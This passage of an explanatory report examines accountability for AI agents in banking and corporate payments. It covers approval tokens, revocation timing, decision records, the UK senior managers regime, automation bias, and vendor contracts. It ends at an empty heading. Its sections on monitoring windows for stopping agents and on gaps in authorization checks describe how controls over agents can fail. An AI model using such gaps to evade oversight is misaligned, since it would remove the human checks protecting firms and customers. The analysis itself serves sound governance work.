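Suppose the EUR 480,000 payment is fraudulent before it is approved, and nobody tampers with it afterwards. A criminal has sent the manufacturer a forged email, and an employee has replaced the supplier's bank details with the account ending 9920. Another employee calls the number in the email to confirm the change. The agent proposes a payment to 9920, and the group treasurer approves it. The token is genuine, unexpired and unused, and its fingerprint matches, so the system sends the money to the criminal and keeps a complete record of the payment.

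Gong and colleagues explain this limit by dividing governance into three classes. They developed the classification for blockchains, which are shared ledgers that can enforce rules automatically, but it is just as useful for a company's own payment system.

Conditions in the first class are "encodable", meaning software can enforce them. Examples include the EUR 10,000 limit, the number of approvers, the mandate's expiry date and the rule that two approvers need separate keys. The software can check whether a payment meets these conditions, but not whether the conditions were wise.

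Other matters are only "attestable". Someone can sign a statement that the supplier delivered the goods or confirmed its bank details. Software can check who signed the statement and whether it has changed since, but the statement may still be false. In this fraud, the employee signed in good faith a statement that a call had taken place.

People must still judge whether EUR 10,000 is a sensible limit, whether the group treasurer understood the payment, and how to correct an instruction that was valid but wrong. Requiring three signatures does not show that any of the signatories understood what they were signing.

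Companies can sometimes move part of a question from one class to another. The manufacturer's phone system could send the dialled number to the control system, which would compare it with the number that was on file before the email arrived. The control system could block the payment until someone had called the right number. It would still rely on an employee's word for what the supplier said.

### Changes between approval and payment

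An approval can also become outdated even if the payment stays the same. Suppose the real supplier calls at 10:10 and says it never changed its bank details. The payment to 9920 still matches its token, which is valid until 10:17. As written, Gong and colleagues' execution formula includes no check for new information or withdrawal of the mandate since the token was issued. They acknowledge that an institution needs rules for withdrawing tokens already in circulation, but they did not test how quickly a withdrawal takes effect.

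Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt (2026) focus on this interval in *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*. Their control makes its final decision at "commitment", when the bank accepts the payment internally and records it. At that point it checks, among other things, the current mandate, policy, evidence and system configuration, and whether anyone has revoked the authority. It also requires one of three kinds of human control.

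In automatic mode, the mandate permits the agent to act alone. In approval mode, the payment needs a valid human approval that satisfies:

valid(z, t) ∧ bind(z, a, m, p, γ, sₜ)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so both conditions must hold. The first is that approval z is valid at time t. The second is that it applies to this act a, under mandate m, policy p, system configuration γ and the state of the decision sₜ. If any of these changes materially, somebody has to approve the payment again. For example, the group treasurer's approval at 10:02 no longer counts once an employee records the supplier's call at 10:10.

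In monitoring mode, the agent may proceed while a person watches, provided that person could realistically stop it. Kurz and colleagues add up the time needed to detect a problem, notify someone, assess the problem and stop the payment. The total must fit within the time left before the bank commits the payment. If these steps take nine minutes, monitoring can work for a payment that the bank commits in ten minutes, but not for one it commits in ten seconds, however attentive the treasury manager is.

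Kurz and colleagues tested their rules on 144 sequences of events. In some, authority or evidence changed before commitment. Their reference version of the rules blocked the payment in 123 sequences. A system that relied on earlier information released 23 of those 123 payments, while both versions that checked the current state released none. As in the test by Gong and colleagues, the researchers wrote the cases, and no language model took part. The two successful versions shared some code, so a mistake in it could have affected both.

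The same timing problem affects shared limits. Suppose the manufacturer's agent has already paid a supplier EUR 45,000 today and proposes two more payments of EUR 4,000 each. Either payment alone would fit within the daily limit of EUR 50,000, but together they would bring the total to EUR 53,000. The system therefore has to check the limit and reserve the money in one step, before it considers the next payment.

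Kurz and colleagues also want the bank to match each potential loss from payments going wrong with a source of money that can cover it. For example, EUR 1 million of insurance for domestic payments would not cover a fraudulent foreign one. In their tests, adding all the available cover together wrongly allowed 69 of 576 combinations of losses and cover.

The manufacturer's suppliers would soon stop delivering if a control held every payment to avoid the bad ones. Kurz and colleagues therefore want each held payment to have a responsible person, a permitted next step and a deadline. If the deadline passes, the case goes to someone else, but the payment still needs authority before it can go out.

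### Paying the same invoice twice

Marking a token as used prevents its reuse, but the system might issue a second token for the same approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) identifies this as a separate weakness. Suppose the agent submits the EUR 480,000 payment and the connection to the bank fails before confirmation arrives. The agent asks again and receives a new token with a new nonce. If the first payment went through, the supplier receives EUR 960,000 in total. Gong and colleagues tested only the reuse of an old token, so their result does not cover this case.

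The manufacturer could prevent a second payment by recording that the approval for this invoice permits only one, however many tokens the system issues. In the design described in *ToolFence* (2026), the system reserves that single use before sending the payment, marks it as used once the payment is confirmed, and makes it available again only after verifying that the payment did not happen. If the outcome is unclear, somebody has to ask the bank whether the payment went through, which takes longer than trying again but costs much less than recovering EUR 480,000.

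### What a decision record can prove

Gong and colleagues' prototype records 13 pieces of evidence for each case, including the intent, the mandate, the policy version, the decision and the outcome. An auditor can use these to rerun the decision and check whether the system followed its rules. In their test, the direct agent recorded about 38% of these pieces and the prompt policy design about 54%, which was not enough to rerun any decision.

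A system can follow the rules entered into it and still break the rules the institution approved. If the policy committee approves a limit of EUR 10,000 and an administrator enters EUR 100,000, the system will enforce the EUR 100,000 limit. Kurz and colleagues tested a similar error by reversing a priority as it passed from the institution to the system. The system followed the reversed instruction every time and chose a different way of handling the payment in 96 of 576 cases. An auditor therefore needs the original approved rule as well as the one the system used.

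*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) sets out what different records can establish. A matching hash can show that a record has not changed since the system calculated the hash, but not that its contents are true. A signature shows which key signed the record, but somebody may have stolen the key. A log shows which events passed through the logging system and may omit others.

Brömme suggests measuring such omissions with a simple ratio:

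C = M / N

In this formula, C is coverage, N is the number of events that should have left a record, and M is the number of those events that have a valid record. Suppose the manufacturer's bank statements show 100 payments above EUR 10,000 in March, and the auditor finds approval records for 97 of them. Coverage is 0.97, and someone has to explain the other three payments. The auditor has to take N from the bank statements, because payments without an approval record would not appear in the approval log.

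A complete approval record can support the claim that the group treasurer approved a payment of EUR 480,000 to a particular account at 10:02 under version 12 of the policy. Brömme notes that it does not establish that the approver understood the consequences.

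## What makes a named person's accountability real

A name in a log matters only if somebody can question that person and impose consequences, and if the person had a fair chance of catching the problem. The manufacturer's records can show that the group treasurer approved EUR 480,000 at 10:02, but not whether the treasurer studied the payment for ten minutes or clicked after two seconds.

### The approver, the owner and the senior manager

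Several people can be answerable for one agent, and their roles are easy to confuse. For example, a bank might use an AI agent to recommend whether to lend to small businesses. A loan officer approves or rejects each recommendation. The head of credit operations owns the agent, so they set its limits and can suspend it. Above them, an executive runs all business lending. UK regulation calls that executive a senior manager and makes them personally answerable for the area.

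Suppose a faulty update leads the agent to recommend refusing 300 sound applications in a month, and loan officers follow 280 of those recommendations. Each officer has to explain their own refusals. The owner has to explain why nobody tested the update or noticed that refusals had jumped. The executive never saw the files and wasn't expected to, but should be able to say who was in charge of testing updates, what reports they received from the lending teams, and what they did in response.

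The loan officers are the easiest to find because their names are next to the decisions. If the bank investigates only the officers, it will find 280 separate mistakes and miss the update that caused them.

### The UK's senior managers regime

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most UK financial firms. Parliament created it because regulators had punished very few senior bankers after the financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that executives had "promptly donned the blindfolds" because they knew they would not be punished for what they could not see.

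Under the regime, a firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management function. The regulator is either the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Each senior manager has a statement of what they are responsible for, which the firm must update after any significant change. A supervisor can use these statements to find out who ran business lending on the day of the faulty update, even if that person has since left. Below this level, the firm itself must certify each year that staff whose jobs could cause significant harm are fit to do them.

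It is less obvious which senior manager answers for an AI agent. The FCA and PRA told MPs that firms do not need a dedicated senior manager for AI. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects many firms to look to the chief operations function, which normally runs technology. But the lending executive decided to use the agent, and the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to be accountable for AI in their own business areas, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The bank could make the lending executive responsible for what the agent may decide and the operations chief responsible for keeping its systems secure and working. If neither executive's statement of responsibilities covers the agent, each can say the other was responsible.

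The statement of responsibilities supports a legal "duty of responsibility". A regulator can penalise a senior manager if it proves all of the following:

- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- At the time, the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach happened.
- The manager did not take the steps that a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

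Parliament originally planned to hold the manager responsible unless they could prove they had taken reasonable steps. It dropped that plan before the regime started, so the regulator now has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps.

The last condition is usually called the "reasonable steps" test. Under its guidance, the FCA will judge a manager's conduct by what was reasonable at the time, without hindsight. It considers what the manager knew or should have known, whether they delegated work to someone suitable, and whether they monitored it afterwards. The lending executive is therefore not liable just because the agent failed, but they may still be liable even if nobody told them about the problem.

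### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

The clearest example of the test is a bank's IT failure that did not involve AI. In April 2018 TSB, a UK retail bank, moved its customers to a new IT platform. SABIS, a technology company in the same banking group, built and ran the platform. It did not work properly, and many of TSB's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts, some for months. The FCA and PRA fined TSB GBP 48.65 million in December 2022.

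In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, GBP 81,620. Abarca was the senior manager responsible for TSB's IT, including the services it bought from SABIS. The PRA found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB managed this arrangement adequately. As the project went on, TSB had not properly reassessed whether SABIS could do the job. Before the launch, SABIS assured TSB in writing that it was ready, and Abarca did not question this assurance closely enough. SABIS depended on many other suppliers, and he should have sought better evidence that they were ready too.

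The PRA fined Abarca for breaking a conduct rule rather than under the duty of responsibility. But the rule and the duty both depend on whether the person took reasonable steps, so the case is a useful guide to both. His fine would have been GBP 116,600 without a 30% discount for settling.

An executive who receives a note saying that a bank's lending agent "has passed testing" should ask what the testers tried, what went wrong, and whether they tested the version the bank is about to launch. The executive does not need to rerun the tests.

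The threat to managers is easy to overstate, because cases like Abarca's have been rare and his fine was less than 0.2% of TSB's. Still, a published finding that an executive failed to do their job can damage a career more than a fine of that size.

### Executive certification in the United States

Section 302 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company with shares listed in the United States to personally sign a certification of each quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that as far as they know it contains no material falsehood, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's position. They also take responsibility for the company's controls and confirm that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud involving management.

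Section 906 requires a second, shorter certificate, backed by criminal penalties. An executive who signs knowing the report does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to USD 1 million and up to ten years in prison. If they do so wilfully, the maximums rise to USD 5 million and 20 years.

The prosecutor has to prove what the executive knew, which is difficult in a large company. Richard Scrushy, who had run the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act, over an accounting fraud of about USD 2.7 billion. Several of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

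A UK regulator enforcing the duty of responsibility does not have to prove that a manager knew about the breach. This test suits AI agents better because an executive will rarely know about a particular action an agent took. The criminal penalty in section 906 is far harsher, but it works best against an executive who lies about what they know.

Many US companies ask lower-level managers to sign internal certificates before the chief financial officer signs. If an agent posts 30,000 accounting entries in a quarter, the head of payables might certify that staff reviewed them. The chief financial officer then relies on that certificate, which is worth little unless somebody can say how many entries staff reviewed and what they found.

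### What the FCA expects of senior managers

UK regulators decided early to apply the existing regime to AI. *FS2/23* (2023), the Bank of England's summary of responses to a consultation, reports that respondents considered firms' governance structures and the regime sufficient to address AI risks. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters in December 2025 that the FCA would use the regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agents (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025).

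That left open how much a manager has to do. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a wait-and-see approach to AI. According to a summary of the committee's report by Aveni, which sells compliance software, the FCA's David Geale had said that individuals in firms were "on the hook" for harm caused to consumers through AI. The committee wanted the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 what level of assurance it expected from those individuals. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, reported in January that lawyers were making similar requests.

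Some in the industry argued that holding managers accountable for AI systems they did not fully understand was unduly burdensome. According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA replied that it was reasonable to expect managers to have that understanding. The FCA has the better argument, at least where the firm chose to use the system. An executive who cannot understand an agent well enough to oversee it can decline to deploy it or give it less authority.

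The FCA commissioned the Mills Review to look at how AI could change retail finance by 2030, and published it in July 2026. According to Travers Smith's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the review found the existing rules broadly adequate where a person works as the operator, collaborator or decision-maker. Governance becomes harder where AI does most of the work and people merely approve it. The bank's loan officers may start out as decision-makers and become approvers without a change in job title.

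The FCA's examples of good and poor practice followed on 19 October, in a publication containing 20 short case studies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) traces them to a Treasury Committee recommendation that the FCA had agreed in March to act on. The FCA says that senior managers do not have to become technical specialists, but need to understand enough to oversee and challenge the use of AI in their area. It also considers it good practice for them to own the risks from the design stage, so an executive who first hears about the lending agent a week before launch has started too late.

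This advice is sensible but does not really answer the committee's question. David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, thought the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects. His article for Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), describes a gap in senior managers' accountability. "Enough understanding" could mean reading a two-page summary or spending a day with the testing team. The FCA may be right that the answer depends on the firm, and Rusu has promised to update the examples as the technology changes. In the meantime, Abarca's case gives executives a more concrete idea of what a regulator will ask after something goes wrong.

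The FCA addressed agents more directly in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, the FCA expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand the risks from AI in their area, oversee it effectively, and ensure that controls and escalation routes suit the risks. Firms must be able to show that they understand how autonomous their systems are and what controls they need "in real time and in stress situations". The FCA also reminded firms that it can fine them, ban individuals from regulated work and prosecute.

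The phrase "in real time" adds to the October examples because the oversight an executive needs depends on what the agent does. A monthly report might satisfy a supervisor if the lending agent only makes recommendations, but for an agent that sends payments, the executive would need to know that somebody can stop it at any hour. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments that a customer's agent instructs.

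Regulators are extending the same test to cyberattacks. In November, the FCA, PRA and Bank of England began consulting jointly on cyber risk guidance. The law firm A&O Shearman expects the guidance to affect how supervisors judge whether managers took reasonable steps to protect their firms (*Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance*, 2026).

The government and regulators want to make the regime less burdensome. According to the consultancy ACA's *FCA SM&CR Reforms Go Live*, a proposed second round of reforms would take the certification rules out of legislation, let regulators reduce the number of roles that need prior approval, and repeal detailed legal requirements for statements of responsibilities. Much of that paperwork may be useless, but if firms' statements become vaguer, it will be harder to establish who was in charge of an agent.

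### How well people check an AI system's work

A legal duty can give people a reason to check an AI system's work, but they may still do it badly. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, and researchers separate the errors it causes into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a group treasurer does not notice a changed bank account because the agent raised no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's advice even though better evidence contradicts it, as when the treasurer sees the change but approves the payment because the agent marked it "verified".

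Training does not reliably prevent people from relying on incorrect AI recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. The sample is small and diagnosis differs from accounting, but these were trained professionals who knew that such systems make mistakes.

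Paying people for correct answers does not seem to solve the problem either. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, using puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether its answers were right. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no assistant, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In a later experiment, the researchers paid people for correct answers and told them how they were doing. Performance improved, but wrong answers from the assistant still lowered their accuracy.

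The design of the task also matters. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they found accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Many companies probably build this problem into their payment systems by accident. If the group treasurer can approve a payment with one click but has to fill in a form and call the head of payables to reject it, some bad payments will go through because rejecting them is tedious.

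These experiments tested how people review advice. Less evidence exists on how they approve an agent's actions, and the best of it comes from software development. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it edits a file or runs a command. In a March 2026 post on the tool's "auto mode", Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests. Those users were not necessarily careless, since most of the requests may have been fine.

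Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. That can be reasonable for code, which a developer can usually restore to an earlier version, but a treasury manager cannot reverse an instant payment.

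Approvers can also simply run out of time. Suppose a treasury manager has to approve 400 payments in an eight-hour day:

8 × 60 × 60 seconds ÷ 400 = 72 seconds each

A manager who approves 400 payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, assuming they take no breaks and do nothing else. That is enough time to compare the amount with the invoice, but not to call a supplier. If a proper check takes four minutes, one person can do 120 in a day, so the company needs four approvers.

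The company can't tell from the approval rate whether the manager is reading the payments before approving them. If one payment in 2,000 is fraudulent, the manager will see one roughly every five working days, and someone who approves everything without looking will be right 99.95% of the time. The company could find out more by occasionally adding a forged invoice to the queue and seeing whether anyone stops it, provided a later check blocks the payment if no one does.

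The FCA has also warned, according to Lewis Silkin, that firms can rely so heavily on manual review that they feel falsely reassured while the underlying faults remain. If loan officers keep correcting the same mistake by the lending agent, the bank should fix the agent.

### The moral crumple zone

If people tend to miss errors like these, it can be unfair to blame whoever gave the final approval. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame, though they may have had very little control, and this protects the technological system and the organisation behind it.

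One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots' reaction made the plane stall. The pilots made mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, and they had to take over when conditions were most confusing.

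Finance departments could easily do something similar. A payables agent handles the routine invoices and sends the strange ones to a clerk, who no longer sees enough ordinary invoices to recognize a strange one. When the clerk approves a forged invoice, the clerk's name is in the log, but the names of the people who decided how many payments the clerk would see and what information would be on the screen may not be.

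Elish's argument still allows for the nearest person to be at fault. A treasurer who had the supplier's warning in front of them and approved the payment anyway should answer for it. But it is hard to tell that case from one in which the company gave the treasurer little more than an approval button.

### Conditions for holding someone accountable fairly

Before a company blames an approver, it should check that the approver had:

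- **Information.** The screen has to show what matters, such as a change of bank details two days earlier, and where that information came from. An agent's own summary is not enough.
- **Time.** The approver needs long enough to do the check that the policy requires, including any phone call.
- **Competence.** They have to know what a bad payment looks like. Someone who sees one real fraud a year will need practice on invented ones.
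- **Power to refuse.** They must be able to hold a payment without asking their boss first, and without losing a bonus because the queue got longer.

If one of these is missing, whoever could have supplied it should take on much of the accountability. A manager who gave one employee 400 approvals a day is more accountable for a missed forged invoice than the employee who missed it. The employee still has some responsibility, because somebody who knows they cannot check the payments properly should say so. A written complaint would be good evidence of where the problem lay.

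A company could conclude that approvals by named people are too unreliable to keep. Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, came close to this view in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot do the oversight the policies require. As a result, he argued, the policies make faulty systems look safe and let organisations shift the blame for those systems to front-line staff. Green wanted organisations to show that human oversight works before they rely on it.

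One argument for attaching a person's name to a payment is that otherwise no one has a reason to check it. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) offers some evidence for this. In the study, students did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to miss problems the aid didn't flag or to follow its wrong advice. The study is old, and the students had far less to lose than a treasurer does, but it suggests that accountability can improve checking when people answer for getting the decision right. A manager who answers only for clearing the payment queue on time has a reason to check less.

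A company can meet Green's demand for evidence and still keep a name on each important payment. It can ask a second person to recheck a sample of approvals, as *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a guide for security teams, suggests. The guide also advises leaders to budget the hours that approvals will take. If approvers miss half of the forged invoices in a test, the company should stop treating their approval as a reliable control and either cut their workload or reduce what the agent can do.

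In a regulated bank, those test results should also go to the senior manager. If the manager learns that approvers are missing half of the forgeries and still gives them 72 seconds per payment, it will be hard to argue later that the manager took reasonable steps.

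## When the agent comes from an outside supplier

A software vendor probably built the manufacturer's payables agent on another company's model, and a consultancy probably connected it to the manufacturer's ledger. Banks often rely on outside suppliers too. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, according to Lewis Silkin. The Bank of England put the third-party share at about a third in 2024, although the two surveys are not strictly comparable.

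An institution that buys an agent still answers for what the agent does, even though other companies control much of how it works.

### Who controls what

The model developer trains the model. The agent vendor adds instructions and tools and sells the result as a product. The integrator, often a consultancy, connects that product to the deploying institution's systems, and the institution decides what work to give the agent. One company can fill several of these roles. A developer may sell its own agent, for example, and a large bank may do its own integration.

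| What can change | Who controls it | What the institution can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The developer | Test the model's output, or choose another model |
| The model version in use | The developer, and the vendor if it can choose between versions | Negotiate for notice and time to test |
| The agent's built-in instructions and tools | The vendor | Read the release notes and repeat its tests |
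| Connections to the ledger and the bank | The integrator, on the institution's instructions | Approve or remove each connection |
| Permissions and payment limits | The institution | Set them itself, outside the agent |
| The work the agent does | The institution | Restrict it or stop using the agent |

Updates cause the most trouble because the institution may not know about them. Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium said in February 2026 that firms may have little control over vendors' changes, which often come at short notice (Bank of England minutes). In June they added that the models within one system can be updated independently (Bank of England minutes). A bank that runs a downloadable model on its own servers avoids this problem, since the version changes only when the bank changes it. However, the bank has to do more of the testing and security work itself.

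An agent can also arrive inside a product the institution already uses. A routine update may add an AI feature to an accounting package without anyone at the bank deciding to deploy it. The FSB reports that some banks check vendors' release notes for unapproved AI features. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the FCA's October examples of good and poor practice also cover AI embedded in another system.

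Some faults in an agent bought from a supplier come from the institution itself. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe agents that checked customers' identities for a consumer credit product. The agents used logins with far more access than any of their tasks required. A better model would not have fixed this, because the excess access came from a system designed on the assumption that every user was an employee with a job description.

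### Outsourcing rules

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 28, a firm that uses an outside technology service remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations under DORA and financial services law. It must keep a register of its technology contracts and plan how it would leave any supplier whose service supports a critical or important function.

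UK rules take the same position. Herrington Carmichael's *FCA Approach to AI* names two chapters of the FCA's rulebook that matter to firms using third-party AI. Under SYSC 8, a firm remains fully responsible when it outsources important functions, and its senior staff cannot delegate their responsibility to the supplier. SYSC 15A requires banks, insurers and some other firms to keep disruption to their important services within limits they have set. According to The Paypers, the FCA's November guidance also holds firms responsible for AI agents, whether they built or bought them. The same principle explains why TSB's technology chief could be fined over a system that a supplier built and ran.

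A supervisor can inspect a bank, fine it or withdraw its licence, but has no such powers over most software vendors. If a bank could transfer its duties by contract, it could transfer them to a company the supervisor cannot inspect or penalise.

Some suppliers do face direct supervision. DORA lets EU authorities oversee technology providers that they designate as critical. The UK has a similar regime, although Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported in 2025 that the Treasury had not yet designated any providers. A vendor may also need its own authorisation. The Paypers reports that a company whose agent provides payment services or financial advice can't avoid this requirement by calling itself a technology provider.

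In the United States, guidance on outside suppliers likewise leaves banks responsible for activities they outsource. But Guda and colleagues point out that the revised model risk guidance that regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks therefore have to manage agents under more general risk management practices.

DORA and the UK outsourcing rules don't apply to the manufacturer because it is not a financial firm, but it still can't tell its auditors that the vendor is responsible for its accounts.

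### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties between a "provider" and a "deployer". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. Most of the detailed duties apply only to "high-risk" uses.

Two of these are specific to finance: assessing individuals' creditworthiness or credit scores, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Supplier payments, bookkeeping, trading and loans to companies are not on the list, so the manufacturer's payables agent is not high-risk.

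The duties for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments made that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Suppose a bank buys an agent that assesses applicants for personal loans. The vendor, as provider, has to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation and instructions, build in logging and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The bank, as deployer, has to follow the instructions, monitor the agent, keep its logs and tell applicants that it uses the system. It also has to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. If the agent runs on a general-purpose model, the model's developer has separate duties, including giving the vendor documentation about the model.

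Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A bank could easily become the provider of a high-risk system by accident. This may happen if staff instruct a general-purpose assistant to rank loan applicants by how likely they are to repay, even if the bank doesn't change any code. The bank would then need technical documentation that it may be unable to write. The original supplier generally has to help unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, so suppliers have a good reason to rule them out in their terms. A bank that builds a credit agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

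Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not require a person to approve every loan. Guda and colleagues note that the oversight must match the system's autonomy, and that the provider can build in the oversight measures or leave some for the deployer to implement.

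They also read Article 14 as requiring overseers to have real authority to halt the system. Strictly, that authority comes from Article 26, which requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Even if the vendor supplies a stop button, only the bank can authorize a loan officer to use it.

### What a contract can transfer

A contract can determine which company bears the cost of a failure, but the supervisor is not a party to it. Lewis Silkin reports that firms in the UK survey were paying more attention to audit rights, model updates and liability when they negotiated AI contracts.

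| Term | What it does for the bank | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Promises, for example, that the agent will work as documented | A vendor is unlikely to promise that every output will be correct |
| Indemnity | Makes the vendor cover specified claims, such as a copyright claim | It leaves out losses that the clause does not name |
| Liability cap | Limits what the vendor has to pay, often to a year's fees | The bank bears any loss above the cap |
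| Audit right | Gives access to records, test results and premises | It may not extend to the model's developer |
| Notice of model changes | Gives the bank time to test a new version | The vendor may not know about the developer's change |

DORA makes some of these terms compulsory. For critical or important functions, the contract must give the bank and its supervisors rights of access, inspection and audit, and must require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect the service.

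The FSB suggests that warranties and indemnities can help compensate when a supplier reveals too little about its system. They are a poor substitute for information, because an indemnity pays out after a loss and doesn't help the bank judge whether the agent works. The FSB also suggests extra testing, stricter approvals and limiting the agent to low-risk work at first, which could prevent a loss. Yet according to The Legal 500, 81% of the UK respondents relied on vendor assurance and contracts for highly material third-party systems.

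Model cards, in which developers describe a model's capabilities and limits, give banks only part of the information they need. The FSB notes that they may cover how a model was built but not how to connect it safely to a bank's systems.

A regulatory fine is especially hard to pass on. FCA rules prohibit firms from insuring against FCA fines, and a court might refuse to enforce a supplier's promise to reimburse one.

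Suppliers can also face claims from people who are not their customers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, a case claiming that Workday, a vendor of AI screening software, had acted as an employer's agent. In 2024 a US court allowed the claim to proceed but did not find Workday liable. The paper also reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Neither case would excuse a bank that deployed a faulty agent, because a supplier's liability can exist alongside the bank's own.

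### A silent update to an invoice agent

Suppose a bank pays a vendor EUR 120,000 a year for an agent that sorts 6,000 supplier invoices a month into accounting categories. On 1 March the developer updates the agent's model, and nobody tells the bank. The agent starts to classify some software maintenance as new software. This overstates the bank's profit for the year, because maintenance should be deducted in full that year, while the cost of new software is spread over several years.

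The agent now misclassifies 150 invoices a month, averaging EUR 8,000 each. By the end of May it has put EUR 3.6 million in the wrong category, and the bank has overstated its profit by almost that much in its accounts and its reports to the supervisor.

The developer knew about the update but had never seen the bank's accounting categories. The vendor could have tested the new model on sample invoices, or noticed that results had shifted for several customers at once. The integrator could have set up the connection to record the model version, if the vendor disclosed it, but the integrator's project may have ended long before the update.

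The bank was in the best position to notice the change because it had the results. Before the update, the agent classified 2% of invoices, or about 30 a week, as assets. Afterwards, it classified about 68 a week as assets. If invoices vary independently, chance would typically move the weekly count by only five or six, so a simple chart would have shown the problem in the first week.

The bank could also have run a nightly test on a fixed set of old invoices, as the manufacturer might for each new version of its agent. The update changed the treatment of 2.5% of invoices, so the chance that a random set of n invoices contains none of the affected kind is:

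(1 − 0.025)ⁿ

That chance is about 28% with 50 invoices and less than 1% with 200. The bank has to run this test on a schedule because it would not otherwise know about a silent update.

Guda and colleagues found a similarly hard-to-notice fault in their identity-checking agents. The agents' document store still held an outdated policy, so the agents requested extra checks for customers who no longer needed them. Internal audit or routine observation uncovered the problem, rather than a simulated attack.

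The bank answers to its supervisor for the incorrect reports. Within the bank, the agent's owner has to explain why nobody investigated when the number of assets more than doubled. If the contract required the vendor to notify the bank, the vendor has to explain to the bank why it didn't. Sorting invoices may not count as a critical or important function under DORA, in which case the bank would have had to negotiate the notice clause itself.

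The bank paid the right suppliers the right amounts, so the EUR 3.6 million is not a cash loss. But suppose correcting the accounts costs EUR 400,000 in staff time, consultants and extra audit work. If the vendor broke a promise to give 30 days' notice of updates and its liability is capped at a year's fees of EUR 120,000, the bank bears at least EUR 280,000. If the contract said nothing about updates, the vendor may not have broken any promise, and the bank may recover nothing. Whether the vendor can recover what it pays from the developer depends on a separate contract, probably with its own cap.

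### Answering for a system that the institution cannot inspect

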